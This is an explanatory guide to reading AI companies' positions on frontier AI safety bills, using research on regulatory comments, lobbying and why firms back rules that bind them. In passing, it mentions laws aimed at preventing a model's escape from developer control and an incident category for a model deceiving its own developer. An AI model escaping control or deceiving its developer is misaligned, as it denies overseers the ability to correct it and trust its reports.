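# How to interpret AI companies' positions on safety legislation, using studies of regulatory comments

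## What a company's position on an AI safety bill consists of

AI safety legislation places legal duties on frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Legislators usually define these developers by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes by their revenue. The legislation is meant to prevent severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design, or a model's escape from its developer's control. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have already enacted such laws, while members of Congress have proposed several competing drafts.

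A company's position on an AI safety bill consists of everything it does to influence the bill over the bill's life. Companies write to legislative committees, propose amendments, endorse or fight bills, and fund campaigns. They also belong to trade associations, which lobby for many companies at once, often without disclosing which members back a position. A company's formal letter is the easiest part of its position to find, but it means little unless the reader knows which version of the bill it addresses and what legislators could still change.

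### How a state bill becomes law

A legislator introduces the bill, and the chamber's leaders refer it to one or more committees that handle its subject. Committee staff write an analysis that explains the text, summarizes the arguments and lists supporters and opponents. The committee then holds a public hearing and votes. If the bill passes, it goes to the full chamber for a vote, and if it passes there, it goes through the same stages in the second chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it.

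Amendments can come at almost any of these points, including very late. California's SB 53 had already passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection 10–0 when legislators amended it on September 5, 2025. The committee heard it again six days later, and its staff warned in their analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

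A bill's text can also change after the governor signs it. In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a "chapter amendment", a second statute that revises the first. The state's RAISE Act went through this process, so a company that failed to persuade the legislature could still try to persuade the governor's office.

### How an agency makes a rule

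Statutes often leave details to a government agency, which fills them in by issuing rules. Pierce's *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (2015) describes the procedure that US federal agencies follow, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, considers written comments from anyone who submits them, and issues a final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.

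Courts also require that an agency's proposal "adequately foreshadow" the final rule and that the agency respond to well-supported criticism. If the agency fails to meet either requirement, a court may strike down the rule. According to Pierce, this gives agencies a strong reason to settle the main questions before they publish anything. The stage before the proposal takes about twice as long as the stage after it, and much of that earlier stage consists of private meetings with interested parties.

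Unlike an agency, a legislature doesn't have to reply to the letters it receives, and it can rewrite a bill in its last week. An agency also keeps a public file, the docket, containing the proposal, the comments, the final text and the agency's reasons for its changes. The California Policy Center's *AB 2063* describes a February 2026 bill, which the Center supports, that would require the California legislature to post all position letters submitted through its online portal, starting with the 2027–28 session. The fact that legislators still needed to propose this shows that less of the record is public for a bill than for an agency rule.

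### The positions a company can register

A company's letter to a committee normally has one of five headings. None is legally binding, but the company risks its credibility with legislators, who will remember whether it kept its word.

| Position | What the company tells the committee | What it commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The bill should pass in its present form | Backing for that version only |
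| Support if amended | The bill should pass once it contains certain changes | Support, if legislators make the changes |
| Concerns | The bill has problems | Nothing |
| Oppose unless amended | The bill should fail in its present form, but certain changes would end the company's opposition | An end to its opposition, which may mean neutrality and not support |
| Oppose | The bill should fail | Nothing that an amendment would trigger |

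Committees record these labels differently, even within one legislature. Under the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff list "oppose unless amended" as plain opposition. They leave "support if amended" off the list, though they read those letters and keep them in the bill's official file. The Senate's housing committee had a similar rule in 2019–20, according to the California State Senate's *Position Letters* page, and treated letters of concern as no position. The California Senate Human Services Committee notes neither conditional position. The Assembly privacy committee's SB 53 analysis listed "oppose unless amended" under its own heading.

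If two companies ask for the same amendment, but one files under "support if amended" and the other under "oppose unless amended", the Senate privacy committee's list will show only the second, as an opponent. A company's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it took no part in the debate over the bill.

A listed position may also be out of date. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee assumes that an organization's last letter still stands until a new one arrives. The Assembly's housing committee likewise makes each organization responsible for updating its letter, according to the California State Assembly's *Position Letters* page. An organization may therefore still be listed as an opponent after the bill has been amended and it has lost interest. For joint letters, the Senate privacy committee asks for the name of every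 organization that signs and of a person responsible for each one's position. This identifies the members of an ad hoc coalition but not the companies behind a trade association, which signs as a single organization.

### What frontier AI bills require

An obligation is one binding duty in a bill that specifies who must do what, by when and under what conditions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European rules, an international set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The duty common to all of them is that the developer must write and publish a safety framework, often with sensitive passages removed. This framework is the developer's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. California's law largely lets the company set its own safety standard, but the company must explain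 its approach and faces a penalty if it fails to follow its framework.

Incident reporting covers failures that the framework doesn't prevent. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not stop every serious failure. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. New York's usual limit is 72 hours. For Illinois, CSIS gives 15 days, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives 72 hours, so anyone who needs that figure should check the statute.

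The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Several of California's categories of incident apply only after someone has been harmed. A federal draft from June 2026 would drop that condition, but it would also omit one of California's categories, a model's deception of its own developer.

Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing staff who report dangers or violations. Its strength depends on whom it covers. California's law protects employees who assess or manage critical risks, but not contractors. According to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped the protection from the RAISE Act.

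In an outside audit, an independent evaluator tests a company's models or checks its compliance. Illinois requires one every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an independent evaluator. The June 2026 federal draft would go further than Illinois by creating a licensing system for auditors and requiring a new assessment every six months.

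People use "liability" to mean two things. The first is civil penalties, which a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. The state laws rely on these, with maximums of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The second, stronger meaning is responsibility for harm that the company's model causes. The closest federal proposal to this is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Senate negotiators wanted one in the draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

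That draft would also give the government power to halt a model. In 2024, California's SB 1047 instead proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It concluded that the idea had lost support, but a version giving the power to the government appeared in Congress in the autumn of 2026.

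The definitions determine which companies these duties apply to, so an amendment to them can weaken the duties without changing the clauses that most readers will check. California's heaviest obligations apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and took in over $500 million in the previous year. Raising the computing threshold would narrow every duty the law places on developers. Raising the revenue threshold would release some companies from the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, though they would still have to report incidents.

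### The main bills in order

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: two members of Congress release a draft Great American AI Act, which would override some state laws for three years.
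- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).
- July 23, 2026: House members propose the FRONTIER Act, with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Senate negotiators' draft with a duty of care becomes public.
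- November 19, 2026: three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act.

Much of the federal argument concerns preemption, the override of state law by federal law. The Great American AI Act draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By contrast, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposed SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could add stricter rules of their own. A company's support for "a federal standard" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which duties under state law the standard would remove.

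### Dilution, good faith and capture

Dilution is a change that narrows an obligation, makes it harder to check or makes it easier to breach without consequence, without adding an equivalent. Legislators dilute a bill if they remove an annual audit and add nothing, but they may not if they replace the audit with a state inspector who has the same access to the company's records. The term does not imply that the original duty was good, and some duties are unworkable enough to deserve cutting.

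A company engages in good faith when the record shows it seeking a workable version of a bill's protection and accepting that version when offered. Suppose a company objects that it cannot investigate an incident within three days and proposes ten, and legislators agree. If the company then withdraws its objection, an observer can see that it meant what it wrote, at least on that point. The observer can also see if the company instead raises a new objection to the same clause, although that is fair when the amendment created a new problem.

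Neither definition includes motive, because a letter is poor evidence of it. Companies write to persuade, and they know that a committee may quote them. A company that fears a clause will backfire and a company that dislikes the cost will both call the clause unworkable, probably in much the same words. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 unless amended complained that it exempted small developers who could build dangerous models. That complaint could have come from someone who wanted a stronger law or from someone who wanted the bill to attract more opposition. Motives may also be mixed, or differ between a company's researchers and its lobbyists.

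Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. It means that an industry has, through its own actions, steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A lenient law does not prove capture, because legislators can write one without industry influence, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has set a demanding standard of proof for it.

### Why studies of regulatory comments help

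Observers have only a handful of AI bills to learn from, and much of the bargaining over them happened in private. Agency rulemaking provides far more evidence. For each rule, researchers can use the docket to break comments into separate requests, compare the proposed rule with the final one, and record which requests the agency granted and whether each change made the rule stricter or weaker. They can then repeat this across many rules. One study that Pierce discusses covers ninety Environmental Protection Agency emission standards for toxic air pollutants.

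A match between a request and a change does not prove that the request caused the change, because the agency may have had other reasons or heard the same point from someone else. Counting granted requests can also understate a company's influence, since private meetings before the proposal can shape a rule so thoroughly that the company has little left to ask for in its comment. Applying these results to legislatures requires further caution, because an agency has to justify its changes in court, whereas a legislator can accept a company's amendment in exchange for a vote on an unrelated bill and never explain why.

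## What studies of comments and amendments have found

Early studies found little sign that agencies favored business when they revised their rules. In *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Martino Golden examined 11 rules from three US agencies. Comments seldom led to significant changes, no matter who sent them, although agencies tended to make a change when commenters agreed it was needed. In *When Will They Listen?* (2013), Shapiro notes that Golden and others who used this approach relied on agencies' published explanations and interviews with officials, and did not look at individual comments. With only 11 rules, Golden would probably have detected a huge business advantage but not a moderate one.

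*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) used more evidence, covering over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and reached a different conclusion. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. According to Shapiro, the data covered rules with a fairly low public profile, so the result may not hold for fiercely contested rules.

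The finding about shares has two possible explanations. When nearly all the comments on a rule come from business, companies may have flooded the agency with comments, or nobody else may have minded the rule much. Shapiro also summarizes a 2007 study in which Amy McKay and Susan Webb Yackee found that, when both sides commented, the side with more substantive comments tended to win changes. Together with Golden's point about agreement, this suggests that a company's letter has the most influence when no one writes on the other side. On an AI bill, companies are more likely to go unopposed on definitions and thresholds than on the headline duties.

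Later studies haven't settled the matter. Pierce reports that when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its ninety air-toxics standards in response to comments, 83% of the changes weakened them. But Maraam Dwidar compared the wording of coalitions' comments with that of about 350 rules and found no advantage for coalitions that included businesses, as she explained in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), a Niskanen Center podcast episode. The most influential coalitions combined different kinds of organization, such as a company and a civil liberties group. Dwidar also found that businesses rarely build coalitions, however, so her results provide little evidence about companies that comment alone.

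### Which requests agencies grant

For his own study, Shapiro chose 12 prominent rules from seven agencies, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. Agencies group comments by issue when they publish their responses, and he used these groupings to identify 708 issues. For each issue, his research assistants recorded what the commenters wanted and whether the agency changed the rule. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues.

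By Shapiro's count, agencies agreed to 54% of requests to clarify wording but only 38% of requests for a substantive change. They accepted 29% of economic arguments and 14% of legal ones, although they wrote their longest replies to the legal arguments. Shapiro suspects that commenters and agencies both write the legal passages for a judge who may later review the rule.

The direction of a request mattered much less. Agencies rejected 65% of requests for stricter regulation and 59% of requests for weaker regulation, only a slight tilt towards industry. It also made no difference whether several commenters raised the same issue. This seems to conflict with McKay and Yackee's finding, but they counted comments on each side of a whole dispute, while Shapiro looked at single issues.

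Organized letter-writing campaigns are even less successful. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared campaign requests to the EPA with the changes the agency made, on five dimensions such as which businesses a rule covered and when it took effect. It found that 19% of the comments matched the changes on all five dimensions and 54% matched on none. Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly help the groups behind them. Coalitions succeeded more often when they recruited more members of Congress, but those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

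Shapiro's 42% is hard to interpret as a measure of influence. He left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them would have taken too long, so some of the most contested rules are missing. His method also counts removing a monitoring requirement the same as making a minor change to a form. Shapiro also suggests that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can appear responsive later, or may give way only on points that leave the core of the rule intact.

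An agency's first draft is therefore not a neutral starting point. Rachel Augustine Potter, in the same podcast episode as Dwidar, describes agencies writing longer and less readable proposals when they expect close scrutiny from interest groups and the courts. The sponsor of an AI bill can similarly include a severe duty in the first version to trade it away later. A company that gets such a duty removed has won less than a comparison of the two versions would suggest.

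Finer measurement helps with some of these problems. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey argues that researchers should compare the individual commands that rules give to regulated parties instead of whole documents. Fan and Yao (2026) apply that approach to EPA rules in *Who Gets Heeded?* If most proposed obligations fail to survive, as Leahey's title says, many objections from a company that objects to nearly everything will appear to succeed by coincidence.

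### Whose interests a successful letter serves

A company can win a change to a rule without improving the rule. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether the changes companies won helped the people the rules were meant to protect. They studied governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, on matters such as public companies' disclosures, executive pay and shareholder rights.

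Managers and shareholders can want different things from such rules, so the researchers had two hypotheses. Companies might write to the SEC because they know things it doesn't, in which case their influence should benefit shareholders. Or managers might write to protect themselves from oversight, which would harm shareholders.

The sample covers 25 rules that the SEC finalized between 2007 and 2023. Du and colleagues set aside more than 400,000 form letters and used the language model GPT-4 to classify each of the remaining 6,621 letters as pro-management, pro-shareholder or neutral.

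| Who wrote | Letters | Average length in words | Share favoring management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 327 | 2,186 | 96.0% |
| Legal consulting firms | 197 | 3,137 | 76.7% |
| Trade associations | 311 | 3,526 | 73.6% |
| Academics | 188 | 5,091 | 28.7% |
| Individuals | 4,122 | 368 | 8.4% |

The companies that wrote letters also tended to have features that economists associate with weak control over managers, such as a chief executive who also chairs the board. This fits the second hypothesis, but the 96% figure should be read with care because Du and colleagues counted a letter as pro-management if it favored lower compliance costs, which shareholders might want too. A letter asking for a later deadline because the company couldn't meet the first one would probably be in the same category as a letter asking for no rule at all.

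Du and colleagues measured influence by identifying 49 material changes between the SEC's proposed and final rules. A material change drops a provision, alters its coverage or threshold, adds a condition, rewrites it substantially, or meaningfully adjusts what companies must do to comply. The researchers excluded another 100 changes that only clarified the language or adjusted the format. The SEC cites letters on both sides when it explains a change, so the researchers could tell which letters had asked for it and which had opposed it.

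The researchers scored each letter by its net aligned changes, the number of changes in its favor minus the number against it. Public companies' letters scored 0.354 higher than academics' letters, or roughly one extra favorable change for every three letters. The advantage persisted when the researchers controlled for the letters' length and sophistication. They infer that the SEC gives weight to who is writing, perhaps because large companies can afford to challenge a rule in court. The effect was stronger when a company's letter closely resembled those of trade associations or legal consulting firms, so a company's own letter may show only part of the campaign that made it effective.

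Du and colleagues then examined share prices. If a company had improved a rule for its shareholders, its shares should have risen relative to the market when the SEC released the final text. They first compared companies that had argued for management. Over three days, shares of those whose letters the SEC cited in explaining a pro-management change fell by 0.718% relative to the market, while shares of those without such a citation rose by 0.676%. The gap of about 1.4 percentage points would rarely arise by chance.

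This is good evidence that the influence served managers, though it doesn't prove that the letters caused the changes. The SEC might have been engaging in what Du and colleagues call "regulatory theater", proposing overly strict rules and planning to relax them regardless of the letters. They reply that investors would have expected this, so prices wouldn't have moved when the SEC relaxed the rules. But investors could have expected the SEC to relax the rules without knowing which provisions it would change. Prices would then have moved even if the letters had made no difference.

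Observers can't run the same test on an AI safety bill. Governance rules protect shareholders, so a fall in the share price suggests that a rule now protects them less. But AI safety laws protect people outside the company, and its shares might rise after an amendment that removed either useless paperwork or an expensive safeguard. Observers can still work in the same order as the researchers, first deciding whom the rules are for and then checking whether the changes helped those people.

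### Why agencies cite comments they reject

The SEC cited about 61% of public companies' letters somewhere in its final rules, but under 7% of letters from individuals. Du and colleagues warn that a citation shows only that the SEC considered a letter, so these rates don't measure how often commenters got what they wanted.

Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, measured that difference across the federal government in 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. He used software that compares the meaning of texts to track changes in the binding provisions, separately from the explanatory preamble. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups.

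Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they wanted. The threat of a lawsuit also comes mainly from regulated companies. Pierce points out that a company can always ask a court to review a rule that imposes costs on it, but courts often refuse to hear an individual who would have benefited from a rule that the agency declined to issue. An agency therefore has good reason to answer the company's arguments especially carefully, even when it intends to reject them.

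Love's result and that of Du and colleagues can both hold because they measured different things. Love asked how often a citation comes with a change, while Du and colleagues asked whose letters come with more changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency receives 100 requests from companies and 100 from citizens' groups. It cites 60 of the company requests and grants 20 of those 60. It cites 10 of the citizens' groups' requests and grants 5 of those 10. The agency has refused 45 of the 70 requests it cited, nearly two-thirds, but companies have won four times as many changes as citizens' groups.

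Love's figure may also understate influence. Some commenters write to defend a provision, and they succeed when the agency leaves it unchanged. And software that looks for differences in meaning might miss a small edit with large effects, such as a one-digit change to an AI law's computing threshold.

Acknowledgment of an AI company's views is weak evidence that the company influenced a bill. A committee analysis may describe the company's objection at length, or a governor may thank the company for its advice, but neither shows that the company changed the law. An observer has to look for the change in the text itself.

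### Amendments and votes in legislatures

Researchers know less about legislatures, partly because few legislatures systematically record which groups lobbied on which bill. The study closest to the research on comments is by McKay, who also worked on the 2007 paper about competing comments. *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* linked lobbyists' requests for the 2009 health reform, which became the Affordable Care Act, to records of who had hosted fundraisers for members of Congress. Among those who lobbied the committee that wrote the reform, lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for its members were four times as likely as the rest to have a member introduce their request as an amendment.

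Introducing an amendment is easier than passing one. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* reports that most of the amendments in question never made it into the bill. A legislator can please a donor by introducing an amendment that has no chance of passing. The fundraisers may also have changed nothing, because lobbyists choose whom to help. In *What do campaign contributions buy?*, McKay found that health lobbyists were especially likely to give to members of the committees drafting the act. If they picked members who already agreed with them, those members might have introduced the same amendments without a fundraiser.

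Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, examined whole bills instead of amendments. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organized interests must disclose which bills they lobby on and what positions they take. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, and lobbying against a bill predicted it best. Lobbying also strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but Butler and Miller found no sign that it won over legislators on the committees handling the bills.

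These are correlations, and groups may choose to oppose bills that are already in trouble. Still, the pattern helps in interpreting the positions that companies register. If opposition is the most effective kind of lobbying, a company that files "oppose unless amended" is offering to give it up in exchange for amendments, and that offer may be more useful to a bill's sponsor than a promise of support. The pattern also means that roll-call votes are a poor measure of influence. A bill that never gets a hearing produces no vote, and if leaders blocked it at a company's request, a letter may be the only public trace of the company's role.

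*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The researchers decided which legislators were lobbied, so they could separate cause from coincidence. They tested whether lobbyists' policy expertise influences legislators and found no effect. Three lobbyists are a small sample, and the result doesn't cover money, threats of opposition or a long relationship with the committee chair. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that companies shape laws mainly by explaining technical facts.

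Frontier AI could be an exception, because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that many scholars consider AI regulation vulnerable to capture, partly because regulators depend on companies for this knowledge. In the paper's data, however, business comments cited less evidence than comments from universities or civil society groups.

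### What carries over to AI bills

Most of the method for studying comments on rules also applies to bills, because an observer can check each request against a bill's text just as well. The observer can also separate clarifications from substantive changes, as Shapiro did, and note whether anyone argued the other side.

The percentages don't apply to legislatures, because agencies' duty to answer significant comments helps produce them, and legislators have no such duty. Levin (2025), writing in the Yale Law Journal Forum, explains that the Supreme Court has come to treat this duty as a procedural requirement in its own right. A company can challenge a statute in court, for instance as unconstitutional, but it can't win by showing that a committee never answered its letter. So if companies do well in legislatures, it must be for other reasons, such as their ability to keep a bill off the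 agenda.

The quality of an argument may also count for less with bills than with agency rules. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied letters that members of Congress sent to the SEC about its proposed rules between 2010 and 2022. The agency was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others, and it responded more to better comments. A committee chair has far more power over a bill than over an SEC rule, so a sponsor who needs the chair's cooperation can't judge the chair's request only on its merits.

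Bargaining makes it harder to tell whether a company's request caused an amendment that matches it. If a company asks legislators to remove an audit requirement, the sponsor might remove it to win the vote of a member who disliked audits anyway. The text would be the same if the company had persuaded the sponsor. Legislators may also trade one duty for another, cutting the audit while strengthening whistleblower protection. Someone who examined only the audit clause would miss the stronger protection.

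The incomplete record also makes it hard to calculate a success rate. Even for agency rules, *DOCKET* (2026), a large collection of rulemaking data, had to draw on 16 separate federal sources and could extract usable data from only about 71% of the comments. With a bill, many requests never enter any public file. A company that made twenty requests in private meetings, won two and mentioned only those two in its public letter would appear to have won everything it asked for. Another might win ten requests that nobody outside the room knew about. Nobody can compute a figure like Shapiro's 42% for AI bills without knowing how many requests legislators refused.

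Research on AI rules is not yet a good substitute either. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, but they could not test whether the comments had any influence because many of those proceedings had not produced a regulation.

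## Why companies sometimes support rules that bind them

The public companies that wrote to the SEC nearly always favored management, often by asking for lighter duties. Yet companies sometimes endorse rules that will cost them money, and a few have helped to draft them. Companies can have several commercial reasons for endorsing a rule, so an endorsement doesn't prove good intentions. What we should expect a company to ask for, and what would make it withdraw its support, depend on its reason.

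| Why the company supports the rule | What it should ask for | What should weaken its support |
|---|---|---|
| The rule costs competitors more | Duties that competitors find hard to meet, with few exemptions for them | A redesign that spreads the cost evenly |
| The rule matches what the company already does | Wording close to its own policies | A duty that goes beyond its current practice |
| One rule replaces many | A single standard that overrides the others | Freedom for other governments to add their own rules |
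| The rule heads off a stricter one | A moderate bill, while a stricter one looks likely | The collapse of the stricter bill |
| Support earns public trust | A visible role and freedom to advertise its compliance | Enforcement that would expose its failures |
| Its leaders believe the danger is real | Duties that reduce the danger, including outside checks on the company | Evidence that the rule won't reduce the danger |

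### Rules that cost competitors more

The economist George Stigler made the best-known version of the commercial argument in 1971. He concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep newcomers out. His evidence came from state weight limits on trucks and occupational licensing.

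This explains why a whole industry might want a rule, but companies in the same industry often disagree. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, accounts for such splits with a model of two companies that sell the same product. A rule raises both companies' costs, but not equally, so the company with the smaller increase can take sales from the other. Its profit is

(a − 2c + d)² / 9

where a is the level of demand, c is the cost the rule adds to each unit the company makes, and d is the cost it adds to each unit its competitor makes. A stricter rule therefore raises the company's profit only if d is more than twice c. For example, the company would gain from a rule that cost it $1 per unit and its competitor $3. If the rule cost them $1 and $1.50, both would lose.

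It is harder for a company to gain from a rule when some of its competitors don't have to follow it. Kennard extends the model to include foreign producers that are exempt from the domestic rule. If two domestic companies compete with two foreign ones, one domestic company benefits only if the rule costs the other more than four times as much as it costs the first. Without the foreign companies, the rule would only have to cost the other more than twice as much.

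Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 US climate bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The bill passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries, but gaps in the records reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. He estimated competitors' costs from their locations, because companies in areas that depended on coal could expect to pay more.

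A company was about 70% more likely than the base rate to lobby for the bill when its competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above the average. Whether the company itself was in a high-cost area made no clear difference. But few companies lobbied for the bill, so the increase was well under one percentage point. Kennard acknowledges that the result is only a correlation.

Two of Kennard's cases illustrate this. The aluminum producer Alcoa, which ran most of its smelting on hydroelectric power, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a coal-burning utility, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. In Colorado, the electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then discovered that the requirement was much harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and by 2007 it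 was campaigning for a stricter one.

### Rules that companies expect anyway

A company may also support a rule that it would prefer not to have. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that a company's strategy depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from regulation and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that expects to lose will oppose a rule when pressure is low. When pressure is high, it hedges, which can mean proposing a moderate rule in the hope of avoiding a costlier one. A company that expects to gain supports the rule when pressure is high, but may stay out of the debate when the rule has little chance of passing.

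Meckling developed this argument using the European Union's emissions trading scheme. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, applied a version of it to American oil and gas companies, electric utilities and carmakers from the mid-1990s to 2020. They call support "sincere" if it matches a company's commercial interests, regardless of whether the company cares about the public, and "strategic" if it goes against those interests. They draw this distinction because strategic support can quickly turn back into opposition when the politics change, whereas sincere support should last.

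In their account, most of these companies at first opposed climate policy. Some moved to mostly strategic support as political pressure grew. Later, a growing number became sincere supporters because policies and markets had changed what was profitable. Support that begins as a tactic can therefore become reliable, although a history of three industries can't show how often this happens.

The same study describes how companies come to want one rule for everyone. After Germany began requiring catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a Europe-wide rule. They were already paying for the converters, and a European rule would make their competitors pay too. Companies that sell in several markets can also save money if they have to meet only one standard.

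Companies can try to prevent a law by restraining themselves first. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a program, so they don't show that legislators dropped a bill because of one.

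*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a mathematical model of a company, a regulator and activists who can organize a boycott. When the regulator is present, the company restrains itself to preempt public regulation. Without the regulator, being able to regulate itself hurts the company, because it gives activists a reason to keep boycotting until the company gives in. So a voluntary safety policy may be both a real improvement and a way to reduce demand for a law.

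Opposition can also be misleading. *Breaking ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, describes companies that adopt "strategic opposition" because of dynamics within their coalition. An AI company that stays silent while its trade association fights a bill could be responding to similar dynamics, or it could be letting the association raise objections it would rather not raise itself.

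### Telling the reasons apart

Several of these reasons would lead a company to make the same request. Suppose a developer already tests its models for dangerous abilities and asks legislators to require such tests. It would have to change little to comply, while competitors would have to catch up. Its leaders may also think that untested models are dangerous, which would explain why it started testing. The same explanations could apply to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

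A request that the law cover competitors is also hard to interpret, because a developer worried about safety and one that only wanted to burden its competitors would both make it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that competition might lead AI developers to release products faster and spend less on safety research. A developer with that worry has a good reason to want its competitors under the same rule, because it could lose business if it slowed down alone.

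A bill that would require something the company doesn't yet do helps distinguish between these explanations. A company that only wants the law to match its current practice should resist the new duty, while one whose leaders fear the danger may accept it. If the duty would also cost the company more than its competitors, commercial advantage over them can't explain its support. Support under these conditions is the most informative, but it is probably rare, because companies have few reasons to offer it.

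Timing helps identify hedging. If a company backs a moderate bill while a strict one is advancing, then loses interest when the strict one fails, it was probably trying to keep the strict one from passing. If the company continues its support, its motive is harder to infer. It could believe in the bill, expect a commercial advantage, or be reluctant to look inconsistent in public.

A company may ask for a single federal AI law because one rule is simpler to follow or because it wants to escape strict local rules. The request fits both explanations until the company responds to a strict federal draft. If it wants simplicity, it should be willing to accept a fairly strict law that replaces the others, but if it wants to escape local rules, it will support a federal law only if it is weaker.

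Belief in the danger is the hardest reason to test, since leaders who fear a danger may still oppose a duty they consider useless. Investors can also limit how far leaders act on their beliefs. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found that the US companies most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. They argue that such companies can't easily accept costs now for gains later. So a company's opposition to an expensive safety duty is weak evidence that its leaders think the danger is imaginary.

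### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company in the United States, spent years supporting a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over its products. The case is unusually well documented because litigation made many of the company's internal papers public.

The FDA tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, but cigarette companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that power. Legislation to give the FDA that power passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), but did not become law until June 2009. PR Watch's *Philip Morris/Tobacco-Free Kids FDA Bill Resurfaces* traces the bill to years of negotiation between Philip Morris and a single health group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

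Philip Morris gave some of its reasons for supporting the bill. *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*, in Convenience Store News, reports that the company praised an earlier version for helping to define national standards. The company also wanted guidance on how the FDA would evaluate claims that a product reduced smokers' exposure to harmful compounds. In *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, also in Convenience Store News, a lawyer for its parent company, Altria, predicted that supporting the bill would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the most responsible cigarette company.

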